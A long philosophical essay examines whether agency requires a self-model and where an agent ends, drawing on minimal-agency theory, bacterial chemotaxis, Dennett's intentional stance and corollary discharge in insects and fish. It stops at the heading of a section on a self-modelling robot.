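# Agency without a self-model: whether an agent needs a self, and where an agent ends

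## The question and the notions it uses

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Philosophers and biologists agree that people are agents and stones are not, but they disagree about many cases in between, including insects, bacteria, companies and robots. One question in the philosophy of mind and action is whether an agent also needs a self, or whether something could pursue goals and respond to its surroundings without representing itself, or without any feeling of being someone. A related question is where an agent ends. If acting means acting on something else, there should be a boundary between the agent and its world, but it is then unclear where that boundary lies, whether it can move, and whether an agent could exist without one.

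The forum essay *Does robust agency require a self?* argues that agency which holds up in a changing or hostile environment requires the active maintenance of a self distinct from that environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Japanese and Buddhist philosophers have discussed the possibility of action that needs no self. These positions may be compatible, so anyone asking whether agency needs a self has to specify which kind of self they mean. The essay uses "self" to mean a process of self-production, which even a bacterium carries on, and deliberately leaves consciousness out. Someone could accept its thesis and still hold that a person can act without a sense of being someone.

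### Four things "self" can mean

The thinnest sense of "self" is a boundary between what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment, such as a cell's membrane. An observer could draw a boundary around any collection of things. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the example of a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp, which someone can call "the workplace" although only convenience makes them one system. They therefore want a boundary that the system draws for itself.

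Self-maintenance is activity by which a system keeps itself in existence. A living cell takes in matter and energy, rebuilds its own parts, including its membrane, and dies if it stops. This description doesn't require the cell to represent itself. Barandiaran and his co-authors hold that a self and the norms it lives by emerge together from this kind of organization. One could also read the "self" in "self-maintenance" more weakly, as only a reflexive pronoun, like the one in "self-cleaning oven".

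A self-model is an internal state that stands for the system itself (its body, actions or states) and that the system uses as a representation of itself to guide what it does. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), which describes experiments on a small neural network, gives an unusually concrete version. A variable inside the network counts as a self-representation if it improves the prediction of observations that the network itself caused, if a linear decoder can read it from the network's persistent state, and if the network's own dynamics maintain it without outside supervision. A network can predict future observations from past ones without any such variable.

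The sense of self, finally, is the experience of being someone. Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, works with the traditional definition, consciousness of oneself *as oneself*. The last two words exclude the person who catches sight of herself in a mirror and fails to recognize who it is. He then separates six forms of this consciousness:

- thinking of oneself as oneself
- experiencing one's location as one's own
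- experiencing one's body as one's own
- experiencing one's bodily actions as one's own
- experiencing one's mental states as one's own
- experiencing one's mental actions as one's own

Millière argues that each of the six can be missing while a person remains conscious, so "she lost her sense of self" is incomplete until we know which part she lost. In *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, Millière and colleagues warn against confusing a temporary loss of self with selflessness in the sense of kindness to others.

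The familiar idea of the self as a simple, unchanging thing that owns a person's thoughts seems to enter here only as something a self-model might portray, perhaps wrongly. *Self unbound*, a paper on drug-induced loss of the self, argues that the brain's representation of such an entity is false but useful, because it ties perception and thought together. Millière takes no side on whether selves exist, and his definition works either way, since an experience as of oneself could be an illusion.

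In a healthy adult all four are present at once, which probably explains why people use one word for all of them. But in each of the six possible pairs, one can be present without the other.

- Boundary and self-maintenance: a wheeled robot's chassis holds its parts together as one moving thing, but the robot does not rebuild those parts as they wear out.
- Boundary and self-model: a raindrop has a surface and represents nothing.
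- Boundary and sense of self: a skin cell has a membrane, and hardly anyone supposes that there is a feeling of being that cell.
- Self-maintenance and self-model: a robot arm may carry a stored model of its own joints and plan every reach with it, then wait for a technician to replace a burnt-out motor.
- Self-maintenance and sense of self: a patient under deep anaesthesia has no experience of being anyone, while her cells go on repairing themselves.
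- Self-model and sense of self: the network in *From Prediction to Self* has fewer than 100,000 parameters, and a decodable "self" variable inside it would be poor evidence that the network feels like someone.

The last of the four senses can be divided further, into causing an action and feeling that one causes it. Psychologists call the feeling the sense of agency. *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* (2021) reviews experiments that reduced people's sense of agency just by making it harder to select an action fluently, regardless of how predictable the outcome was. The participants still acted, which shows that causing an action and feeling that one causes it can vary separately. Because the feeling weakened but did not vanish, the studies don't show that a person could act well without it.

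### Agent, environment, action, norm, representation

"Agent", like "self", has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a very loose sense in which anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, so agents are everywhere. Since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers have mostly used a much narrower sense, in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for reasons. On the most common theory, an action is something caused in the right way by desires, beliefs and intentions. Suppose you turn on the light because you want to see, and this alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting him is still your action, because you turned on the light on purpose.

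That account suits adult humans. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from it struggle to give any positive account of simpler agents, and she treats elementary, intentional and conscious forms of agency separately. For the simplest form, Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description meant to be uncontroversial: a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. This is commonly called minimal agency. The key terms in the description need explaining.

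An agent's environment is the part of the world outside the agent that affects the agent and that the agent affects. It therefore doesn't include everything outside the agent. For example, a galaxy too faint to make any difference to a pond is not part of the environment of a bacterium in that pond.

An action is something the agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it. Energy use is a bad test of this difference. A gliding bird is heading somewhere, even though the wind does nearly all the work. Barandiaran and colleagues also compare a person diving from a cliff with a person falling off it. Gravity and air resistance govern both bodies alike for almost the whole descent. The dive is an action because, in a split second at the edge, the diver changed how she was interacting with the world.

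A norm is a standard by which what the agent does can succeed or fail. A hunting cat can fail to catch a mouse, but a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but no norm of hers applies to them, so we don't count them as her actions. "Goal" suggests a state to reach and "norm" a condition to stay within, though the difference hardly matters for very simple systems. It does matter whose norm it is. When an engineer grades a pump as working well or badly, the grade reflects the engineer's purposes. Barandiaran and colleagues count only norms that arise from the system's own organization.

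A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and can therefore be wrong about it, like a map with a street in the wrong place. When a system has one is much disputed in the philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields successful predictions. Realists require the right internal states, with the right contents. Kim Sterelny adds that behavior plausibly explained by a desire, which represents what it is a desire for, can sometimes be explained equally well by a drive, a simpler mechanism that need not represent anything. This dispute matters for self-models because a self-model is a representation. The less a system needs in order to represent anything, the more systems will count as representing themselves, so two people may agree about every fact of bacterial chemistry and still disagree about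 whether bacteria have self-models.

### What hangs on the answer

People who call something an agent usually make other claims about it too, such as that it has its own goals, that events can be good or bad for it, or that it is to blame for something. Each of these claims may presuppose a different kind of self.

If goals come from self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues think, then a bacterium has at least one goal, to go on existing, while a chess program has only those borrowed from its makers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, this view implies that present artificial systems are not even minimal agents. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2026) traces the most basic type of agent back to a protocell (a simple precursor of the living cell) interacting with its surroundings to stay alive, and he hopes to build from there to an account of reasons and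 human agency. It is harder to say whether the bacterium has interests. One may think that food is good for the bacterium just as water is good for a plant, or that nothing is good for a being without experience. The second view makes interests depend on consciousness, though not obviously on a sense of self.

Responsibility seems to require more than action does. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), naturalistic accounts of free will and moral responsibility typically presuppose deliberation, which is the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and select the one that best serves one's goals. Harry Frankfurt held that persons must also care which of their desires move them. A smoker who wants not to be moved by her craving has to represent the craving as hers, which already involves some self-modelling. Alfred Mele replies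 that arguments of this kind describe refined sorts of human agency, not agency as such. If he is right, a self-model could be necessary for blame but not for action.

### Four test cases

The first case is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. It has a membrane and a metabolism, and it steers by changing how its flagella rotate, so the sugar around it tends to increase over time. An observer sees it travel through space, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that the bacterium encounters only a succession of changing intensities and has no access to its own displacement. The case tests whether a boundary and self-maintenance are enough for agency when nothing in the system appears to represent the system. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some biologists refuse to apply the word "agency" to any organism except humans. It also contrasts organisms, which have goals, with hurricanes, which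 are also organized flows of matter and energy but "just are". *Biological agency* argues at length against the idea that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of simple organisms. That argument can succeed without settling this case, because a bacterium whose every movement has a mechanical explanation might still be doing something by itself according to a norm.

The second is an ideal planner that models everything except itself. Suppose a computer predicts how the rest of the world would respond to each of its possible actions, then takes the best action. Its model includes the weather, the furniture and the neighbours, but not the computer. This planner deliberates in the full sense just described, and the definition of deliberation refers to a model of the world but does not specify whether it must include the modeller. The case tests whether the most demanding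 kind of agency requires a self-model. A planner missing from its own model would also seem unable to foresee somebody unplugging it, but that leaves open whether it is a poor agent or not an agent at all.

In the third case a meditator reports that the boundary between herself and the world has gone, then gets up and makes tea. Her skin and metabolism are unchanged, and her brain presumably still keeps track of her arms. She reports losing an experience, so her case tests whether action needs a sense of self. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self*, insist on asking which sense of self has changed, because the term covers everything from a person's life story to basic bodily processes, and Buddhist traditions differ over what practitioners should give up. There is also a dispute about what such reports establish. Fink (2020), in *Look who’s talking!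 Varieties of ego-dissolution without paradox*, uses the term "non-egoic" for experiences that feel like something but contain no felt self. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, argues that a subjective dimension persists even in drug-induced ego dissolution, the temporary loss of the sense of self or of its felt boundary, and if he is right, the meditator may have lost less than she thinks.

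The last case is an agent for which nothing is external, which can mean two different things. One is a person who sincerely takes the whole universe to be herself, but who still has a skin and can burn her hand on a kettle. Her case tests how far an agent's boundary depends on what the agent takes itself to be. The other is a system that really has nothing outside it, as is presumably true of the universe as a whole. This case tests whether agency needs a boundary at all. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that one cannot speak of a system and its environment in an undifferentiated volume of gas. The universe has plenty of structure, but there is nothing else for it to act on. However, a person can act on part of herself, as when she scratches her own arm, and it is not obvious that something could not act only in this way.

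## What the simplest agents must have

Describing minimal agency as a system doing something by itself, according to norms, in an environment leaves a lot open. Barandiaran and colleagues make the description more precise with three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They hold that an agent needs all three and nothing else. On their account, then, the simplest agent needs a self-model only if these conditions require one.

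### Individuality, asymmetry, normativity

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. The argument for this condition is a regress. Suppose a robot is one thing, distinct from the floor under it, only because an engineer treats it as one thing. The engineer must then already be one thing herself, and if that in turn depends on somebody else treating her so, the explanation never gets started. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people lend artefacts their identity whereas organisms own theirs. (Whether any boundary is really independent of observers is disputed.)

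Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. This is surprisingly hard to define, because physical interaction runs both ways: the swimmer pushes on the water and the water pushes on the swimmer. The gliding bird already rules out asking which side supplies the energy. One could instead measure which side's changes come earlier and predict the other's, but it would take a large sample of nearly identical jumps to tell the dive from the fall in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation:

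dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the whole set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetric because they have the same form. The asymmetry comes from p, the part of Q that the agent can alter, because the change in p depends on S alone. The agent alters p only during some interval T, since agents don't have to act all the time. In the diver's case, a short sequence of muscle movements takes her from standing on solid ground to free fall. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would have produced a hop, so Q has to include the position of the cliff.

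The paper admits that whether a quantity counts as a parameter or as an ordinary variable is often up to the person who writes the model. If so, the asymmetry condition brings back the observer's choice that the individuality condition was supposed to eliminate.

Parkinson's tremors fail the normativity condition, although they meet the other two. An interaction can also satisfy a system's norms without being that system's action. When a cat pulls her kitten close in winter, she keeps its temperature within the range it needs to survive. This satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the cat is the one acting. Similarly, passive osmosis may be good for a cell, but nothing in the cell's organization brings it about.

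Barandiaran and colleagues argue that living things such as bacteria and kittens have norms of their own because they are precarious. A rock goes on existing if nothing happens to it, but a metabolism exists only while its reactions keep running, and they run only under certain conditions. So the system has to do something to keep existing, and it can fail. Their simplest example is a protocell that pumps ions out through its membrane against the chemical gradient. The protocell makes the membrane itself and changes what the membrane lets through, which helps keep its internal concentrations at levels it can survive. On their view, this is enough for agency, even though the protocell doesn't move from place to place.

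### The definition contains no self-model

The three conditions describe what an agent is like. Barandiaran and colleagues also define the kind of organization that would produce those features, without using the notion of agency in the definition. Slightly simplified, a system S is an agent with respect to a particular interaction with an environment E if:

- S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation
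- E consists of the processes outside S that affect S and that S affects, and S depends on conditions that depend on E
- S alters the constraints on its interaction with E, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S

The network is a self in the sense that it maintains itself, and the processes that belong to it determine its boundary. No clause mentions an internal state that stands for S. On this account, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes could in principle be patterns of neural activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions.

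The protocell seems to act according to the norm of staying in existence without having a self-model, or comparing its present condition with the condition it ought to be in. The concentration inside affects the pump, the pump affects the concentration, and if this loop keeps the concentration within bounds, the protocell has met the norm. The protocell doesn't need a state that represents those bounds, even though we can specify them. The paper concedes, however, that it doesn't explain exactly how a system can be "sensitive" to norms that arise from its organization as a whole.

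### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

Chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, is a harder test because it looks so much like a search. The best-understood case is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The numbers below are rounded textbook figures that vary with strain and conditions.

The cell is about two micrometres long and has several flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward at about 25 micrometres per second. This movement, called a run, lasts about a second and carries the cell a dozen body lengths. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

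The cell can't choose that direction, but it can delay the next tumble when conditions are improving. Runs up a gradient therefore last longer on average than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the food. Babcock and McShea point out in *Agency as Internal Control* that in a uniform medium, runs and tumbles continue but take the cell in no particular direction.

To know whether things are improving, the cell compares concentrations over time. Roughly, it sets the last second against the three seconds before that. A much longer memory would be useless, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell well off its course within about ten seconds. The comparison works as follows:

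1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
2. The binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. This enzyme adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Less of it means fewer tumbles, so the run continues.
4. Meanwhile other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors. Methylation makes the receptors more active again, and over some seconds it cancels the effect of the binding.

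Because methylation lags, it reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the current concentration. The amount of phosphorylated CheY depends on the difference between these two concentrations. If the concentration stops changing, methylation catches up and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling, however much aspartate there is.

None of these variables seems to serve as a model of the bacterium itself. Binding tracks the aspartate outside. CheY with phosphate makes the motors switch direction, so one could call it a command, but no other process in the pathway uses it as information about what the cell is doing. The direction in which the motors turn is a fact about the bacterium, but the steering doesn't use a reading of it. Methylation is the best candidate because it records the cell's recent past. However, it records the concentrations the cell has met,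 not the path it took to meet them. If an experimenter suddenly adds aspartate to the water, the cell prolongs its run just as if it had swum into a richer region. The pathway doesn't distinguish changes caused by the cell's own movement from changes that would have happened anyway, and making that distinction is one of the first things one would expect a self-model to be good for.

The pathway just described may not meet the requirement for a norm, because it follows a fixed rule whether or not the result helps the metabolism. *E. coli* also climbs gradients of chemicals that bind to its receptors but that it can't use as food. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the regulation must involve the system as a whole, because a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, acts on the rest like an external constraint. They also list reflexes,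 and other adaptive mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism, as an unsolved problem. Their own example of a bacterial agent is one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism.

One form of bacterial steering better fits the demand that an agent act on its own norms. In energy taxis, the cell responds to changes in its own energy supply, so its behaviour depends on how its metabolism is doing. But this means that the steering uses information about the bacterium itself. I expect most people would say that registering one's energy level is far from modelling oneself, just as a fuel gauge is far from a diagram of the car. Still, the more strictly one reads the demand, the more information about its own condition an agent will probably need.

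### Accounts that start elsewhere

Barandiaran and colleagues base their account of agency on self-maintenance, which might explain why they see no need for a self-model. Other accounts of simple agency start from behaviour, prediction or information.

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (2009) counts behaviour as primitive agency if it belongs to the whole organism and comes from its central behavioural capacities. On this view, a worm acts when it crawls but not when it digests food. Burge doesn't think such an organism has to perceive anything. A review of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he distinguishes perception, which represents things as objective, from the mere registration of information by the senses. Something could therefore be a primitive agent without representing the world or itself.

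The word "central" is too vague. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers the cell nucleus and the central nervous system as what might unify an organism's behaviour, and concludes that Burge's account can't be empirically refuted and is therefore trivial. If "central" refers to a particular organ, bacteria seem to be excluded, since they have neither a nucleus nor a nervous system. If it means whatever coordinates the movement of the whole body, any coordinated movement will qualify. This looks like a serious gap, though a vague criterion could still pick out a real difference.

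Pollon proposes that simple organisms move towards the place that is best for them overall, given several features of the environment that may favour different places. He argues that a definition of basic agency should neither require representations nor rule them out, since we don't yet know how far down the tree of life either agency or representation goes. This seems to me the right method, but it means that a definition that leaves out self-models gives us only a reason to think agency is possible without them, and we still have to look at the organisms.

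Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most of us predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer in the fullest sense.

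Dennett applies the strategy widely, including to clams, chess computers, apple trees and a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. He finds some use for it even with lightning, which an electrician told him always "wants" the best way to ground. On this approach, whether a system has beliefs about itself depends on whether ascribing them improves our predictions. For *E. coli* it apparently doesn't. We can predict the bacterium's runs from "it wants aspartate and things are getting better" just as well without adding "it believes that it is moving".

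One worry is that this makes agency depend on our ignorance, since Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would have no need to treat us as agents. Dennett's answer, which the lecture notes *The intentional stance* reproduce, is that the Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that can be described only from the intentional stance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* bases a test on a similar idea. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but "it wants food" unifies them. A simple thermostat closes its switch in the same way every time, so saying that it wants something unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already explain. By this test *E. coli* looks closer to the thermostat than to the animal, since one pathway accounts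 for most of its steering.

Among these criteria, the most permissive one that relies on internal structure comes from physics. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting incoming data into categories is enough to count as modelling. This requires more than one degree of freedom and some interaction among them. They accept that a single electron could in principle qualify as an agent, if it categorized its interactions by position and spin and those categories influenced what it did next.

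They then distinguish levels. At the lowest, the system only structures its data. Further up, there are feedback loops among its models. Higher still, the system becomes "self-referential", meaning that it takes account of the history of its own activity and may simulate situations it has never met. Something like a self-model therefore appears only in more complex agents, while the lowest agents model only what surrounds them. So even an account that makes modelling the essence of agency doesn't require an agent to include itself in its model.

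I find it hard to accept electrons as agents, even at the bottom of the scale. It is not clear what it would mean for an electron to *categorize* its interactions rather than simply have them. Barzegar and colleagues also suggest that their agents form a subclass of the systems that Barandiaran and colleagues pick out. That can't be right if their agents include electrons, because an electron doesn't consist of processes that keep one another going.

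The table applies the four accounts to three systems. The robot is a small wheeled machine with a fixed program. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss bacteria and robots, and Dennett discusses the thermostat, but I inferred several of the other entries from the definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium in a gradient | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No: its norm is the householder's | Yes, if its metabolism affects the steering | No: its norms and its unity come from designers and users |
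| Burge | No: not an organism | Depends on the meaning of "central" | No: not an organism |
| Dennett | Yes, modestly | Yes | Yes, if the intentional stance predicts it well |
| Barzegar and colleagues | Probably, at the lowest level | Yes | Yes, at a level that depends on its program |

They disagree about nearly everything except that a system can be an agent of the lowest grade without a self-model.

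### Is the definition too narrow?

Engineers often call robots and programs agents, but Barandiaran and colleagues exclude nearly all of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low seems to act on its own behalf, and ruling it out because it isn't alive would be prejudice.

They reply that the robot vacuum cleaner fails to qualify because it doesn't have to act in order to last, not because it isn't alive. After a year switched off in a cupboard, it would probably still work. Its wheels and circuits don't depend on one another's activity to stay intact, so there is no network of processes that would run down, and recharging keeps the robot running but isn't what keeps it in existence. A machine that did have to act to hold together would qualify, whatever it was made of. They also describe their definition as one of minimal agency, which they don't expect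 to fit every legitimate use of the word, and they think ordinary robots can still serve as models of particular aspects of agency.

I think this answers the charge of prejudice, but it leaves open why the source of norms has to be self-maintenance. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, instead requires that an agent acquire control over its behaviour by learning. He considers a simple program that guards a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before moving left or right. At first the program responds to each arrow by moving left or right with equal probability. Each successful block earns a reward that changes these probabilities, and after enough rounds the program usually blocks the attacker. Räz grants this program a very rudimentary agency, because its designers didn't set the probabilities it ends up with. He grants none to a version with the correct responses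 wired in, although that version blocks perfectly from the first round.

*E. coli* inherits its responses, and a memory of a few seconds is hardly learning. Räz himself says that depending on the past is not enough. By his criterion the bacterium seems to be in the same position as the hard-wired program, so he would exclude what Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a paradigm case of an agent, while admitting something they reject. I don't see a neutral way to decide between them. Barandiaran and colleagues are concerned with having something at stake, Räz with having made one's behaviour one's own, and adult humans have both. But Räz's program stores only the strengths of the links between arrows and moves, so learning doesn't require a self-model either.

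### Is it only regulation?

The opposite objection is that the definition is too broad. Kidneys and thermostats also regulate, so if a bacterium is an agent because it regulates its exchanges with the environment, "agent" may just be a grander word for "regulator". Some biologists add that calling bacteria agents explains nothing, because natural selection explains why they have the chemotaxis pathway and the pathway explains what they do.

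Part of the reply is that the definition covers only some regulation. A thermostat regulates a room according to someone else's norm, and the cat regulates the kitten's temperature. Both are regulation, but the three conditions also specify who is regulating what, and for whose sake. In response to the charge of anthropomorphism, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) argues from consistency that if we recognize goals and agency in our own behaviour, it is not obvious why we should rule them out in simpler organisms. This shifts the burden of proof a little, but it doesn't show that bacteria are agents.

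Sweating is a more difficult case. When you sweat, your body changes how it exchanges heat with the air, which helps keep you alive. This satisfies the definition as well as the protocell's pump does, yet hardly anyone would call sweating one of your actions. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it on the grounds that a dedicated subsystem produces it, rather than the whole organism. But that reasoning also counts against textbook chemotaxis. They can either include both, which makes a good deal of physiology count as minimal agency, or exclude both and lose the best-known example of a bacterium acting.

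Pollon instead requires the whole organism to move towards a goal, which excludes sweating and the ion pump but includes the bacterium. The philosopher Fulda defends a similar middle position. He argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. On his view, their agency consists in responding with their overall behaviour to the possibilities for action in their environment. I think a restriction of this kind is better because it keeps "action" closer to its ordinary meaning. It also doesn't require a self-model, since *E. coli* moves its whole body towards food without one.

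## What counts as a self-model

Anyone who denies that *E. coli* has a self-model needs a way of telling when something has one. If a self-model is an internal state that stands for the system and that the system uses as such, there are three conditions to check:

- The state covaries with something about the system itself, such as its posture, its movements or its energy supply.
- The system uses the state to guide what it does, and this works because of the covariation.
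- The state can be wrong. It can occur when the system's body, actions or condition are not as the state represents them.

A tree's rings covary with its age, but the tree doesn't use them, so they fail the second condition. CheY with phosphate attached, which is the bacterium's signal to its motors, fails the third. If a motor jams, a command has failed, but no part of the cell contains false information about the motor. The feeling that your lip is swollen, after a dentist's injection, meets the conditions. It makes you look in a mirror, where you see that the feeling was wrong.

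The test is easy to pass. A bacterium that steers by its energy supply probably passes, because a poison that distorted its energy sensing could make it leave conditions that suit it. Anyone who doesn't want to call a fuel gauge a model can also require that the system be able to use the state to work out something it isn't already registering, such as what it will see when it turns its head. The aspartate pathway fails both versions of the test.

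### Subtracting self-caused input

When an animal moves, it changes what its senses receive. If you turn your head left, the scene slides right across your field of view, much as it would if the room had turned. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain that sensory receptors can't distinguish the two cases, so the central nervous system has to. Biologists call self-caused input reafference and externally caused input exafference.

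One solution is for the motor system to send the sensory system a copy of its command, known as an efference copy. The sensory system uses the copy to cancel the input that the movement should produce:

unexplained input = actual input − predicted input

Suppose a fly turns left at 30 degrees per second, so the scene moves right across its eyes at the same speed. If the fly predicts 30 degrees per second of motion from its own turn, subtracting the prediction from what its eyes register leaves 0. If the surroundings also rotate right at 10 degrees per second, its eyes register 40, and the subtraction leaves the 10 that the fly did not cause.

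Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, used a fly to argue that something like this happens. A fly inside a striped cylinder turns to follow the stripes when the cylinder rotates. This reflex keeps its view steady, but it should stop the fly from ever turning on its own, because every turn sets the stripes moving across its eyes. Yet flies do turn on their own, and one explanation is that the reflex switches off during voluntary movement. To test this, the researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body, which reversed the direction of visual flow. Once the fly started to move, it circled continuously.

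In the example, a left turn now produces an input of −30, and −30 − 30 = −60. Instead of cancelling, the two terms add up, and the reflex drives the fly further to the left. The possible explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Normal fly | Fly with rotated head |
|---|---|---|
| The reflex is always active and nothing cancels the input | Can't turn freely | Circles |
| The reflex switches off during voluntary turns | Turns freely | Turns freely |
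| The reflex responds to actual minus predicted input | Turns freely | Circles |

Only subtraction fits both observations. In the same year, the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other, and the fish also circled. Fukutomi and Carlson report that the circling stopped when Sperry removed the part of the brain's optic tectum that received input from the rotated eye, but removing the forebrain or the balance organs had no effect. Sperry's term, corollary discharge, covers any signal from the motor system that changes sensory processing, and an efference copy is the kind used for subtraction. Kim, Fenk, Lyu and colleagues (2016, *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*) described motor-related signals reaching the fruit fly's visual neurons for this reflex.

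In crickets, a single neuron does this. A male cricket sings by rubbing his wings together, at more than 100 decibels, with his ears close by on his front legs, yet he can still respond to other sounds while singing. Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, showed that this neuron inhibits his auditory neurons in time with the song. When they activated it, it suppressed the auditory neurons, and when they inactivated it in a singing cricket, the inhibition disappeared. Their earlier experiments had ruled out sensory feedback as the cause. The inhibition continued after they removed one forewing, which silenced the song while the other wing kept moving. It also continued after they cut the motor nerves and all the sensory nerves except those for hearing, which left only the motor pattern for singing.

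### Does the cricket represent itself?

The cricket's neuron covaries with singing and changes how the cricket hears. Its signal can also be wrong in a sense, because the inhibition continues after the nerves are cut, even though there is no song. One could reply that the signal stands for the motor command, which did occur, so it was never wrong. Either way, the signal carries very little information, since it reduces hearing at the right moments but doesn't predict what the song will sound like.

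The cricket also doesn't seem to have one "I am singing" signal that all its senses share. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, the circuit that generates the song drives the neuron that inhibits hearing. Singing also inhibits the neurons that detect air currents at the cricket's rear, but Schöneich and Hedwig (2015), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that this inhibition must come from a different pathway. It arrives as the wings open, whereas the auditory inhibitor fires too late, as they close.

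African electric fish come closer to a self-model. They emit electric pulses, and they find prey by detecting the much weaker fields around worms and insects. Each pulse disturbs the prey-detecting receptors for about a tenth of a second. If the brain ignored the receptors during that time, the fish would keep losing track of its prey, so the brain needs to subtract the disturbance and keep the rest. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how the neuroscientist Curtis Bell showed that the brain learns to do this. He paralysed a fish with a drug that stopped the pulses but not the brain's commands to produce them, and he delivered an artificial pulse with every command. At first certain brain cells responded strongly, but over several minutes the response shrank. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the cells responded to the command alone. This response was roughly the original one turned upside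 down, and it too faded after a while.

The upside-down response predicted a sensory effect that no longer occurred. So the fish's brain had a state that depended on its own activity, that it used to interpret its input, and that was wrong for a while. This state also predicted a particular input, so it meets the stricter requirement too. But it represents the sensory effect of one action, and it doesn't seem to require representing the fish as the one who acts.

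In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) give corollary discharge more weight. They call it an active neuronal marking of the distinction between self and other, and say that an animal that has it embodies a self in a richer sense. They also describe a more basic "body-self", an organization of movement, sensing and body shape that lets a many-celled animal act as one unit. This doesn't require corollary discharge, which nobody has yet found in sponges, jellyfish or their close relatives. The body-self seems closer to a boundary with coordinated activity inside it than to a self-model.

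One of their own examples shows that an animal can separate self-caused from external input without representing anything. The swimming larva of the worm *Platynereis* has some of its flow sensors at the very front of its head, where its own swimming moves the water almost not at all, so these sensors respond mainly to other currents. This achieves much the same as subtraction, but no internal state tracks the swimming. Subtraction can require more than a copy of the motor command. A fish goes on gliding after its muscles stop, and the suppression of its flow sense can continue during the glide. A copy of the command would have ended too early, so the nervous system has to allow for the body's momentum.

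*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* presents the efference copy as a way of distinguishing "what is happening to me" from "what is happening out there". That describes what the mechanism achieves, but the mechanism itself may not represent a "me". A circuit can subtract 30 from 40 without representing whose numbers they are. So corollary discharge probably counts as a representation of the animal's own actions in cases like the electric fish, and as something less in the cricket. Whether the fish's representation is a self-model depends on how much of the animal a self-model has to cover.

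Researchers also dispute how far human action depends on predictions of this kind. On the usual account, when a person intends to grasp a cup, the brain forms a motor plan, predicts from it how the grasp will feel, and compares that prediction with the actual sensation. Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, prefer a simpler account, ideomotor theory. On this theory, the person has learned from experience to link movements with the sensations that follow them. Recalling how it feels to hold the cup triggers the movement, and the brain compares the outcome with the recalled feeling, which serves as the goal. This account includes no separate forecast of one's own action, though they note that some recent theories treat the prediction itself as the motor command.

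### A robot that worked out its own shape

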